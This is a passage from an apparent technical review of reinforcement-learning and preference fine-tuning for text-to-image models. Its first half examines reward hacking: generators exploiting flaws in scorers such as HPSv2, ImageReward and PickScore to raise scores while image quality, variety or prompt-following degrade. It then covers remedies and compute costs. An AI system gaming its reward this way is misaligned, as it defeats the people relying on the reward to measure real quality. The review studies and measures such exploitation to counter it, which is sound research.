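HPSv2 does receive the prompt, but DRaFT still pushed its scores far outside their usual range. Clark and colleagues report these averages on the HPSv2 benchmark:

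| Model | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.2355 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.2695 |
| SDXL 0.9 | 0.2773 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.2786 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, DRaFT-LV trained on PickScore | 0.2870 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, DRaFT-LV trained on HPSv2 | 0.3536 |

Training on HPSv2 raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2 score by almost twice the gap between GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and Dreamlike, the best untuned model in the table. It is hard to believe the pictures improved that much. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by only 21% as much. Some of the difference must come from real differences in how the two scorers rate what people like, but the rest is probably exploitation of HPSv2. Clark and colleagues also found that training on HPSv2 tended to produce more colourful and less photographic images, and that models trained on human preference scores sometimes added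 detail when the prompt was for a simple drawing.

### A comparison with 1.5 million prompts

Images with a high reward can also do poorly when people judge them. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward in five ways, using the same 1.5 million user prompts. One was their own policy-gradient method, which is similar to DDPO but adds the original denoising loss to limit drift. For each of 400 prompts, five people compared this method's image with one from each of the other methods. The scores in the table are for prompts from DiffusionDB, the source of the training prompts.

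| Method | ImageReward (training reward) | LAION aesthetic (held out) | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |

ReFL had by far the highest training reward but came fourth out of five with human raters. Reward-weighted training, whose reward was about a third of ReFL's, came second. ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and DRaFT's aesthetic score fell below the original model's.

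DRaFT and the policy gradient reached almost the same ImageReward, so they can be compared at nearly equal reward. People preferred the policy-gradient images. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the scorer's gradient directly, which gives the changes to the pixels that would raise the score. The result fits this explanation, but it comes from one run of each method, and the researchers developed the winning method themselves. They also trained the methods until the reward levelled off, so ReFL and DRaFT might have done better if training had stopped earlier.

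Over-optimisation can also skew a whole set of images without making any single image look wrong, and a reward model that scores images one at a time cannot penalise this. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues measured how evenly generated people were spread over four skin-tone groups. Their measure is 0 for an even spread and 0.87 if everyone falls in one group. It rose from 0.567 for the original model to 0.659 after training on ImageReward alone.

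### TDPO and primacy bias

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of over-optimisation in the training procedure as well as in the scorer. DDPO applies the reward for the finished picture equally to every denoising step. Their method, Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), adds a critic, a small network that predicts the final reward from each unfinished image. The reward for a step is then

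$$\text{final reward} - \text{critic's prediction at that step}$$

If the critic expects a score of 6.0 and the finished picture gets 6.5, the step receives a reward of 0.5. TDPO also updates the generator separately for each denoising step, making 100 updates per batch of samples, compared with two in the usual version of DDPO.

Experiments with TDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used one scorer for training and another for testing. The three pairs were the LAION aesthetic predictor for training and ImageReward for testing, HPSv2 then PickScore, and PickScore then HPSv2. In all three tests, TDPO had better held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp at similar levels of training reward. With 100 updates per batch, as in TDPO, DDPO learned faster but over-optimised more, so frequent updates alone do not explain TDPO's advantage.

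The researchers also compared pictures from models whose images all had an aesthetic score of about 7. Those from DDPO and AlignProp had much the same style, background and sunlight, while TDPO's varied more. The comparison controls for reward, but the examples are few and the study has no human ratings. The test on ImageReward is more convincing than the other two, because in those both scorers build on CLIP.

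Their second explanation is primacy bias, the tendency of a network in reinforcement learning to overfit to its early experience. They suspected that this happened in the critic and tested it by periodically resetting neurons in the critic to random starting values. Over-optimisation got worse when they reset the dormant neurons, those with no activity, and decreased when they reset the active ones. Resetting all the neurons also did harm, but less than resetting only the dormant ones. An improved version of the method, TDPO-R, therefore resets the active neurons.

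They conclude that active neurons carry the primacy bias and that dormant neurons act as regularisation. The first claim is plausible because active neurons hold what the critic has learned. But a reset also makes the critic temporarily less accurate, which could protect the generator by weakening the training signal. The evidence that resets help is clearer than the evidence for why they help. Dormant neurons are also not always useful, since Yun and colleagues linked them to a loss of variety in their prompt-writing model.

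### Newer generators and scorers

Flow-GRPO and similar methods start from much better generators, but over-optimisation still appears in long runs. *DiT-Reward* (2026) ran Flow-GRPO with two reward models and found reward hacking at a similar stage with each. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, invented details accumulated, and the images followed their prompts less closely. The two reward models were trained on the same preference data but pushed the generator in somewhat different directions, which the paper attributes to the networks they were built on.

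*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that in such a run, the training reward and a held-out PickScore first rose together. Later, PickScore stalled or fell while the training reward fluctuated or levelled off. The generator also began to add people to scenes that did not call for them, and drifted towards anime when the prompt did not ask for a photograph.

A more accurate scorer does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimised for HPSv3 that scored highly but broke specific instructions in the prompt. The paper also found that common scorers give too much weight to bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and a focus on people, all of which a generator can add to almost any scene.

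In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of reward on Janus-Pro. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered measures of composition and prompt alignment, and the metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector or on ORM, which scores prompt alignment, raised those measures but lowered aesthetic and preference scores, and the models produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle.

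Whichever reward they were trained on, the generators produced errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training had not removed these errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a fault. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the faultless image, counting a tie as half.

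| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| ORM | 56% |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so HPS provides almost no protection against these faults. The object detector and ORM gave the two images the same score in about 70% of pairs, because an object with a bent handle or an extra leg can still be recognisable. Hong and colleagues made their own scorer, ArtifactReward, by repeatedly rewriting the instructions for a vision-language model until it could separate about 200 faulty and faultless images, so this test suits it particularly well.

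Strong generators have less room for real improvement, so over-optimisation may outweigh the gains sooner. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model. As rewards, they tested PickScore and a new scorer fitted to about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different generators. With either scorer alone, the reward kept rising, while quality soon levelled off and then fell. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the best saved version of the Arena-trained model beat the original in 50.7% of comparisons, and the best PickScore-trained version did so in 46.1%. For Ideogram 4, another strong generator, these win rates were only 26.6% and 33.4%.

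### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is the standard defence, but it limits only how far the model moves from the reference model, whether the move improves hands or oversaturates colour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable gain in the gold score.

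The KL penalty has had mixed results with images. Liu and colleagues needed it to prevent Flow-GRPO from converging on one style, while Xue and colleagues found that it made little difference to DanceGRPO. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found neuron resets more effective than a KL penalty in TDPO. These studies differed in penalty strength, reward and length of training, so they do not show whether the penalty is useful in general.

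Early stopping is simpler and works with any method, but someone has to know when to stop. DDPO's developers inspected the images and chose the last version before quality began to deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that early stopping avoids the collapse without removing its cause. More practically, early stopping can only preserve a gain that training has already produced. Ban and colleagues reported the best of five saved versions of each run, and training on preferences alone still gave no clear improvement over the original.

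Clark and colleagues compared early stopping and a KL penalty with a third remedy, scaling down the LoRA weights after training. Multiplying DRaFT's LoRA matrices by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model between the original and the tuned one. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out reward. Scaling gave a better trade-off between the two rewards than either of the other remedies. It also needs only one training run, whereas the KL penalty needs a new run for each strength. But their KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, so the test may underestimate how well a penalty on the whole process would work.

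### Combining rewards

Using several rewards helps if they have different weaknesses. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained one model jointly on three rewards: ImageReward, an object detector and a measure of skin-tone diversity. It achieved 84% of the ImageReward gain, 66% of the object-detection gain and 77% of the diversity gain achieved by models trained on each reward separately. It also avoided the loss of diversity that followed training on ImageReward alone.

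Hong and colleagues found a similar but incomplete benefit. On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered the overall score on WISE, the test of world knowledge, from 0.469 to 0.451. GPT-4o, the judge, rated the images more attractive but less realistic. Adding the object detector as a second reward raised the overall score to 0.516 but did not remove the distorted objects, which neither reward reliably penalised. With ArtifactReward as a third reward, realism rose from 0.570 to 0.647, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.676 to 0.588. Part of the earlier aesthetic gain had probably come from the exaggerated colours that ArtifactReward discouraged.

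Ban and colleagues added rewards for specific failures they had seen. For each prompt, a language model lists what should appear in the image and, if the prompt calls for strict adherence, what should not. A vision-language model then checks each image against these lists. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the tuned model won against the original, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Training reward | FLUX.2-dev, Arena scorer | FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | Ideogram 4, Arena scorer | Ideogram 4, PickScore |
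|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| With checklist of requested content | 58.9 | 57.7 | 40.1 | 52.4 |
| With both checklists | 64.2 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 53.7 |
| With both checklists and vetoes | 63.5 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 62.6 | – | – |

The requested-content checklist accounts for most of the improvement on FLUX.2-dev. But on its own it won only 36.6% of comparisons, so the preference score also contributed something the checklist did not measure. All the runs on Ideogram 4 added a reward for legible text, because training otherwise made text less legible.

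The vetoes target two problems that the researchers found among 205 failures of an earlier model, garbled text and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. If a detector finds either problem, the program removes any positive preference reward for that image:

$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the normalised preference reward, and $v$ is 1 if a detector flags the output and 0 if not. If the output is flagged, a score of 1.5 becomes zero, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. Passing the detector adds nothing to the reward. Adding the detector's verdict to the reward instead gave a win rate of 52.6% with the Arena scorer, compared with 63.5% for the veto. This is good evidence for using the verdict as a veto rather than adding it to the reward, but the model trained with vetoes was no better overall than the one trained without them.

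The quality of the preference score still mattered. When Ban and colleagues repeated the training with Arena scorers fitted to more votes, the win rate rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all the votes. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a reward model fitted to more data supports more optimisation, although the reward here also included the checklists.

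Live votes on Arena provide a human check. The final FLUX.2-dev model gained 69 points over the original, so people should choose its image about 60% of the time. The version without vetoes or averaging had already gained 57 points, so the votes do not clearly show that those two steps helped. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The researchers did not submit the models trained on preferences alone, so the votes do not show how much the checklists contributed. Most of the researchers work for the company that runs Arena. The votes for both the reward and the evaluation came from the same website, so the gains may be smaller with other users.

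### Averaging weights and preserving variety

*Rewarded Soups* (Ramé and colleagues, 2023) proposed training a separate copy of the model for each reward and averaging the copies' weights, instead of combining the rewards. Developers can change the proportion of each copy in the average after training, so they can try several mixtures without retraining.

The averaged model in Ban and colleagues' table did better than both of the models it was made from. Those two models clearly lost to the original model on 204 and 234 prompts, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. Averaging two saved versions from a single run helped less, which suggests the difference in rewards was important. With 1,000 prompts, the averaged model's lead over the better of the two is convincing for PickScore (62.6% against 58.1%) but not for the Arena scorer (66.0% against 64.2%).

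Averaging cannot remove an error that both models share. When Clark and colleagues mixed the LoRA weights from models trained on PickScore and HPSv2, the images combined the two styles but were still more saturated and detailed than the original model's.

Other methods try to preserve variety directly. Clark and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the aesthetic scorer during training. The images collapsed even when 95% was switched off. They also rewarded large LPIPS distances between images in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images too stylised.

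*SEE-DPO* (2024) adds an entropy term to DPO for images. Entropy is high when a generator spreads its probability over many images. With weight $\gamma$ on this term, the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective becomes

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; e^{\,r(x,c)/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

In the earlier example with two images, the best generator with $\beta = 0.5$ produced the higher-scoring one 86% of the time. Adding an entropy term with $\gamma = 0.5$ reduced this to 71%. The term weakens both the effect of the reward and the pull towards the reference model, so it can make unlikely images more common, including bad ones. The researchers report that the term reduces reward hacking in long DPO runs and increases variety.

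Kang and colleagues' method, Soft Q-based Diffusion Finetuning (SQDF), uses a KL penalty, a store of earlier samples and a discount that gives early denoising steps less credit for the final reward. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) describes DAV, which alternates between searching for varied images with high rewards and training the generator on them. Both papers report high rewards with less loss of diversity. This helps against collapse, but varied images can still exploit the same scoring error. For example, if a scorer overrates sharp detail, a generator can get high rewards by producing many different images that are all over-detailed.

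### Exposure in self-play, DPO and RLHF

Loops that generate images, score them and keep the best are as exposed to the scorer's errors as RLHF is, and the theory of repeated selection predicts that adding rounds acts like weakening the KL penalty. In practice, these loops can also fail before the reward gets very high. In a study by Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, RAFT diverged and came last with human raters, although its ImageReward score had risen less than any other method's. The researchers suggest that RAFT overfitted because each round could draw only on the variety left in the latest model.

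DPO on a fixed dataset does not search for images that a scorer overrates. This limits one cause of over-optimisation, but long training can still exploit errors in the implicit reward. Online DPO with a learned judge reintroduces the search for overrated images. Its preference labels don't reflect the size of the judge's error, but a consistent error still determines the winner every time.

A model trained by self-play against an earlier copy of itself has no external scorer to exploit, although it learns the flaws of its target images. Uneven gains on different scorers do not always indicate reward hacking, as SPIN-Diffusion's results show. Its self-play training improved the aesthetic score much more than ImageReward without using either, perhaps because the target images were attractive but did not always follow their prompts well.

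Training is harder to monitor when the generator judges its own images, because the reward it gives them can rise while its judgement gets worse, as happened in SAIL without human-labelled pairs. A developer therefore needs an outside scorer or human raters to check the results, even if the training uses neither. A critic that trains alongside the generator, as in Adv-GRPO, can correct some errors as they appear, but only by comparing outputs with the images chosen as examples of success.

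None of these experiments compares self-play with DPO or RLHF at equal reward or equal KL divergence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared images at equal reward, but only for RLHF methods. Yuan and colleagues compared SPIN-Diffusion with DPO after different amounts of training and did not measure how far each model had moved from the original. The claim that self-play against an earlier copy is less prone to over-optimisation is therefore based on reasoning about how the method works, not on a direct test.

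Such a test would be difficult to design. Matching the models on PickScore would be unfair to an RLHF model trained on PickScore, because part of its score might come from exploitation. Matching them on KL divergence avoids this, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the same divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. It would probably be most useful to save many versions of each model during training, have people rate images from all of them, and compare the methods on their best version and on how quickly quality falls after it.

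## Sample efficiency: labels, generated images and compute

Papers use "sample efficiency" to refer to several different quantities, and a method can need little of one but a lot of another. Two of them are counts of human labels: new labels, which people make for the training run itself, and earlier labels, which developers already collected for a reward model or a public dataset. The others measure computation, and include reward queries (images that a reward model scores), generated images, gradient steps (updates to the generator's weights) and GPU-hours (running time multiplied by the number of GPUs).

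The choice of measure can decide which method looks better. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues challenge the belief that reinforcement learning is slow by pointing out that their policy-gradient method converged in about 1,000 gradient steps, compared with about 4,000 for DRaFT. But on the same 128 A100 GPUs, the policy-gradient method took 12.1 hours to converge, 44% longer than DRaFT's 8.4 hours, because each of its steps took nearly six times as long.

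### Costs side by side

The table covers one typical run of each method. A dash means a missing figure, not a cost of zero.

| Method and run | Earlier human labels | Reward queries | Generated images | Gradient steps | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, aesthetic score | About 441,000 rated images | 50,000 | 50,000 | – | 12.3 hours on 8 H20 GPUs |
| DRaFT, aesthetic score | About 441,000 rated images | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 hours on 4 TPUv4 chips |
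| Diffusion-DPO, Pick-a-Pic | 851,293 pairs | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| SPIN-Diffusion, three rounds | The choices behind Pick-a-Pic's winning images | 0 | Up to 1.5 million | 750 | – |
| SAIL, three rounds on SD 1.5 | 50,000 pairs | 400,000, by the generator itself | 400,000 | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | No preference labels | One per image | – | Over 5,000 | – |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval | No preference labels | One per image | – | About 1,000 | – |

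The DDPO row combines two runs. Clark and colleagues report how many queries one run took to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4, and Yan and colleagues report how long a separate run took to reach a score of 7.

None of these runs needed new human labels, whereas D3PO's largest experiment used 40,000 new comparisons. People still had to provide the earlier labels, but many projects can share them. Any number of developers can train against the same aesthetic predictor or reuse Pick-a-Pic's preference pairs. However, a reward model can score a new generator's images, while a fixed set of pairs covers only the images already in it.

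### Why reward gradients need fewer queries

In Clark and colleagues' aesthetic test, DRaFT was 200 times as fast as DDPO. If that figure refers to reward queries, DRaFT reached DDPO's score of 7.4 with fewer than 250 images, or about 60 steps with batches of four.

A simplified example shows where such a large gap can come from. Suppose the score depends on $d$ numbers, and $g$ is its gradient, the list of how much the score changes with each of them. A policy gradient has to estimate $g$ by trial and error. It adds random noise $z$ to the numbers, observes the change in the score, $g \cdot z$, and uses $(g \cdot z)\,z$ as its estimate. This is correct on average, but a single estimate is very noisy. After averaging over $N$ trials, the expected squared error is

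$$\frac{d+1}{N}\,\|g\|^2$$

With $d = 100$, it takes 101 trials to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient, and about 10,000 to bring it down to a tenth of that. A backward pass through the scorer gives all 100 values exactly after one query. The gap could in principle be much larger for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose compressed images contain 16,384 numbers. But training doesn't have to learn each number separately, because one change to the shared weights can improve many images at once.

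DRaFT also uses less compute per image than DDPO. A backward pass through a network takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. With $K=1$, DRaFT needs 50 forward passes to make an image and one backward pass through the last step, which is equivalent to about 52 forward passes. DDPO needs the same 50 to make the image, then a forward and a backward pass for each step it trains on, which adds the equivalent of another 150. DDPO therefore uses about four times as much compute per image.

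The exact gradient does not always give the best results, though. In a larger experiment, Clark and colleagues trained several versions of DRaFT on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps with batches of 16, or 160,000 images each. Sending the gradient through all 50 denoising steps gave a score of 0.303, compared with 0.347 for the last step alone. DRaFT-LV reached 0.354. It saves images but needs more reward queries, because it scores each finished image and two re-noised versions of it. This is a sensible trade with a small scorer such as HPSv2, but it would be less attractive if every query went to a large vision-language model.

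The comparison with DDPO is made at equal training reward, but the images may differ in quality, and a method that raises the score quickly can also over-optimise quickly. DRaFT's advantage was far smaller in Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' experiment with 1.5 million prompts, where it used about 1,080 GPU-hours and the policy gradient about 1,550. Both reached similar rewards, but human raters preferred the policy gradient's images. Each group found its own method better, and the tests used different rewards, prompts and base models, so a factor of 200 is not a general estimate of the difference in compute.

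### Training on fewer denoising steps

Most of DDPO's compute per image goes to training on every denoising step, so skipping some steps should save time. Yan and colleagues added AdaScope, which trains only on a middle range of steps, to four existing methods. They measured how many hours each took to reach a fixed training reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using simple prompts about animals.

| Method | PickScore 22, all steps | PickScore 22, selected steps | Aesthetic 7, all steps | Aesthetic 7, selected steps |
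|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 13.2 | 5.37 | 12.3 | 5.16 |
| DPOK | 14.0 | 6.76 | 14.8 | 6.98 |
| D3PO | 15.9 | 9.07 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| TDPO | 12.7 | 7.14 | 9.45 | 4.37 |

The eight results show savings of 31% to 59%, and the abstract gives only the highest. The introduction instead describes costs falling *to* 59% of the original, which would be a saving of 41%.

With DDPO and PickScore, AdaScope cut the time per batch by 42%, from 4.55 to 2.65 minutes. The rough count of passes gives a similar saving of 35%. AdaScope trained on about 27 steps on average, so with a 50-step sampler the work per image would fall from 200 units to about 130. The sampler still has to run every step, because the reward needs a finished picture. AdaScope also needed about 30% fewer batches, which accounts for the rest of the speed-up and supports the argument that some steps give a poor training signal. With D3PO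 and the aesthetic reward, however, it needed about 9% more batches and saved time only because each batch was faster.

AdaScope chooses the range of steps separately for each image, but most of the time saving doesn't depend on this. Training on a fixed range, from step 5 to step 32, took 2.45 minutes per batch, compared with 2.62 for the adaptive version, although the adaptive version learned more from the same number of samples. To find where to stop, AdaScope scores predictions of the finished image at successive steps. It therefore makes many more reward queries per image than DDPO, and saves time only if the scorer runs quickly.

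These tests compare the methods at the same training reward and also report scores the methods did not train on. At an aesthetic score of 7, skipping steps raised DDPO's ImageReward slightly, from 0.97 to 1.03, and its LPIPS, a measure of variety, from 0.581 to 0.672. For D3PO, ImageReward fell from 0.89 to 0.76, so part of its 31% saving came with a loss in quality.

The same results show that models with equal training rewards can differ on other measures. Without AdaScope, TDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7 almost three hours before DDPO, but its ImageReward was −0.47, compared with DDPO's 0.97, and its images varied less. TDPO's developers had found the opposite, so the ranking seems to depend on how researchers set up the methods.

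DiffusionNFT, which doesn't train along the sampler's path, took about a fifth as many gradient steps as Flow-GRPO on GenEval and ended with a slightly higher score. The saving in GPU-hours could be larger or smaller, since the two methods may differ in how many images and how much computation they use per step.

### SPIN-Diffusion and the supervised plateau

Yuan and colleagues plotted the scores of SPIN-Diffusion and supervised fine-tuning against the number of training examples. On the validation prompts, supervised fine-tuning levelled off at a PickScore of about 20.8 after about 50,000 examples, while SPIN-Diffusion reached 21.2. Supervised fine-tuning never matched that score, so the curves can't show how many fewer examples SPIN-Diffusion needs to reach equal quality. They do suggest that beyond a certain point, more supervised training on the same kind of data doesn't raise the score.

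The figure of 50,000 examples is hard to reconcile with the reported settings. The supervised run used batches of 512 and saved a version every 500 steps, so the first saved version had already been trained on 256,000 examples. The version Yuan and colleagues selected as best had been trained on about a million. The curve may come from a different run, or the gains after 50,000 examples may have been small rather than zero.

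The plateau matters because a SPIN-Diffusion example takes much more compute. If a forward pass is 1 unit and a backward pass is 2, supervised fine-tuning takes 3 units per image. DPO runs two images through both the generator and the reference model, which takes about 8. SPIN-Diffusion also has to generate the losing image, so a pair takes about 58 units with a 50-step sampler and no reuse of images. With the same compute, a developer could train on about 19 times as many supervised examples or 7 times as many DPO pairs. If supervised fine-tuning were still improving, the extra examples might be a better use of that compute.

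SPIN-Diffusion achieves its results "with less data", according to the abstract, in the sense that it never uses the losing images from Pick-a-Pic. But it trained for more than twice as many steps as Yuan and colleagues' own DPO run. If their batch size of eight is for each of the eight GPUs, a step covers 2,048 pairs, so SPIN-Diffusion trained on about 1.54 million pairs and DPO on about 720,000. On that assumption, SPIN-Diffusion generated at most about 1.54 million images for training, and fewer if it used some more than once.

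### What SAIL pays for fewer labels

He and colleagues make the strongest claim about label efficiency, since SAIL uses only 5.9% of Pick-a-Pic's 851,293 usable pairs. Over three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAIL generates eight images for each of 50,000 prompts, or 400,000 in total. At 50 steps per image, this takes 20 million denoising steps, which offline DPO avoids.

Scoring each image takes another twenty forward passes, or 8 million for all the images. The table compares the total with that for DPO on the full dataset, counting a backward pass as two forward passes and assuming that training goes through each set of pairs once.

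| Work | Forward passes, in millions |
|---|---|
| SAIL: training on 50,000 human pairs | 0.4 |
| SAIL: generating 400,000 images | 20.0 |
| SAIL: scoring them | 8.0 |
| SAIL: training on 50,000 generated pairs and 12,500 human ones | 0.5 |
| SAIL: total | 28.9 |
| Offline DPO: training on 851,293 human pairs | 6.8 |

On this estimate, SAIL needs about 800,000 fewer labels but about four times as much compute, more than two-thirds of it for generating images. The compute gap narrows if training goes through the pairs several times, since four passes through the full dataset would take DPO nearly as much compute as SAIL's total. Classifier-free guidance would widen the gap, because it runs the network twice per step and would double the compute for generation. Faster sampling greatly reduces that compute. On SDXL, SAIL ran two rounds with 20 steps per image, so it made 240,000 images with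 4.8 million denoising steps.

Comparing 6% with 100% of the human pairs also understates how useful each pair is, because much of the benefit comes from the first pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the 50,000 human pairs alone gave 39% to 47% of the full-data DPO model's improvement, depending on the scorer. On SDXL, it gave 59% of the gain in PickScore and 74% in ImageReward. He and colleagues don't compare SAIL with DPO on 100,000 or 200,000 human pairs, which might have matched it without any generated images. SAIL and full-data DPO also reach close but unequal scores, so the comparison holds quality only roughly fixed.

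SAIL might also need fewer images than it used. For one round, He and colleagues tested pairing two images at random instead of pairing the best with the worst. Random pairing needs only two images per prompt. It gave 81% of the gain in ImageReward that best-and-worst pairs gave and half of the gain in the aesthetic score, but only 18% of the gain in HPSv2. The same number of images could have covered four times as many prompts with two images each, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work better than eight images for fewer prompts.

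### When self-play costs less

Whether self-labelling saves money depends on the price of a label and the price of an image. Suppose a human comparison costs $\ell$ and a generated image costs $g$. If people label the generator's own images, each pair costs $\ell + 2g$. SAIL makes and scores eight images for each pair, and scoring adds 40% to the cost of an image, so its pairs cost $11.2g$. Self-labelling is therefore cheaper when

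$$g < \frac{\ell}{9.2}$$

Pick-a-Pic cost \$50,000, or roughly 6 cents per usable pair. For SAIL's self-labelling to be cheaper, each generated image has to cost less than about 0.65 cents, which allows about 12 seconds per image on a GPU that rents for \$2 an hour. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is usually much faster than that on a modern GPU, so self-labelling should be much cheaper. At two seconds per image, a pair would cost SAIL a little over one cent.

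This calculation assumes that both kinds of pair are equally useful. The generator's labels are probably less accurate than people's, so a developer should set aside some of the savings for human evaluation.

The saving also depends on which datasets and reward models already exist. Pick-a-Pic is public, so a developer who is happy with its images and labels pays nothing for the other 800,000 pairs, and offline DPO is then likely to be the cheapest method. If a suitable reward model exists, it can score fresh images without new labels, and a small scorer takes less compute than SAIL's twenty passes through the generator. Self-labelling makes most sense when neither is available, for example for an unusual artistic style that no public dataset covers. SPIN-Diffusion instead suits a developer who has good images in that style but no comparisons between them.

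He and colleagues suggest video as a promising use for SAIL, because preference data are much harder to collect for video than for images. But video is much more expensive to generate. A clip that takes five minutes to generate on the same GPU would cost about 17 cents. With eight clips per prompt and the same relative cost of scoring, self-labelling would save money only if a human comparison cost more than about \$1.50.
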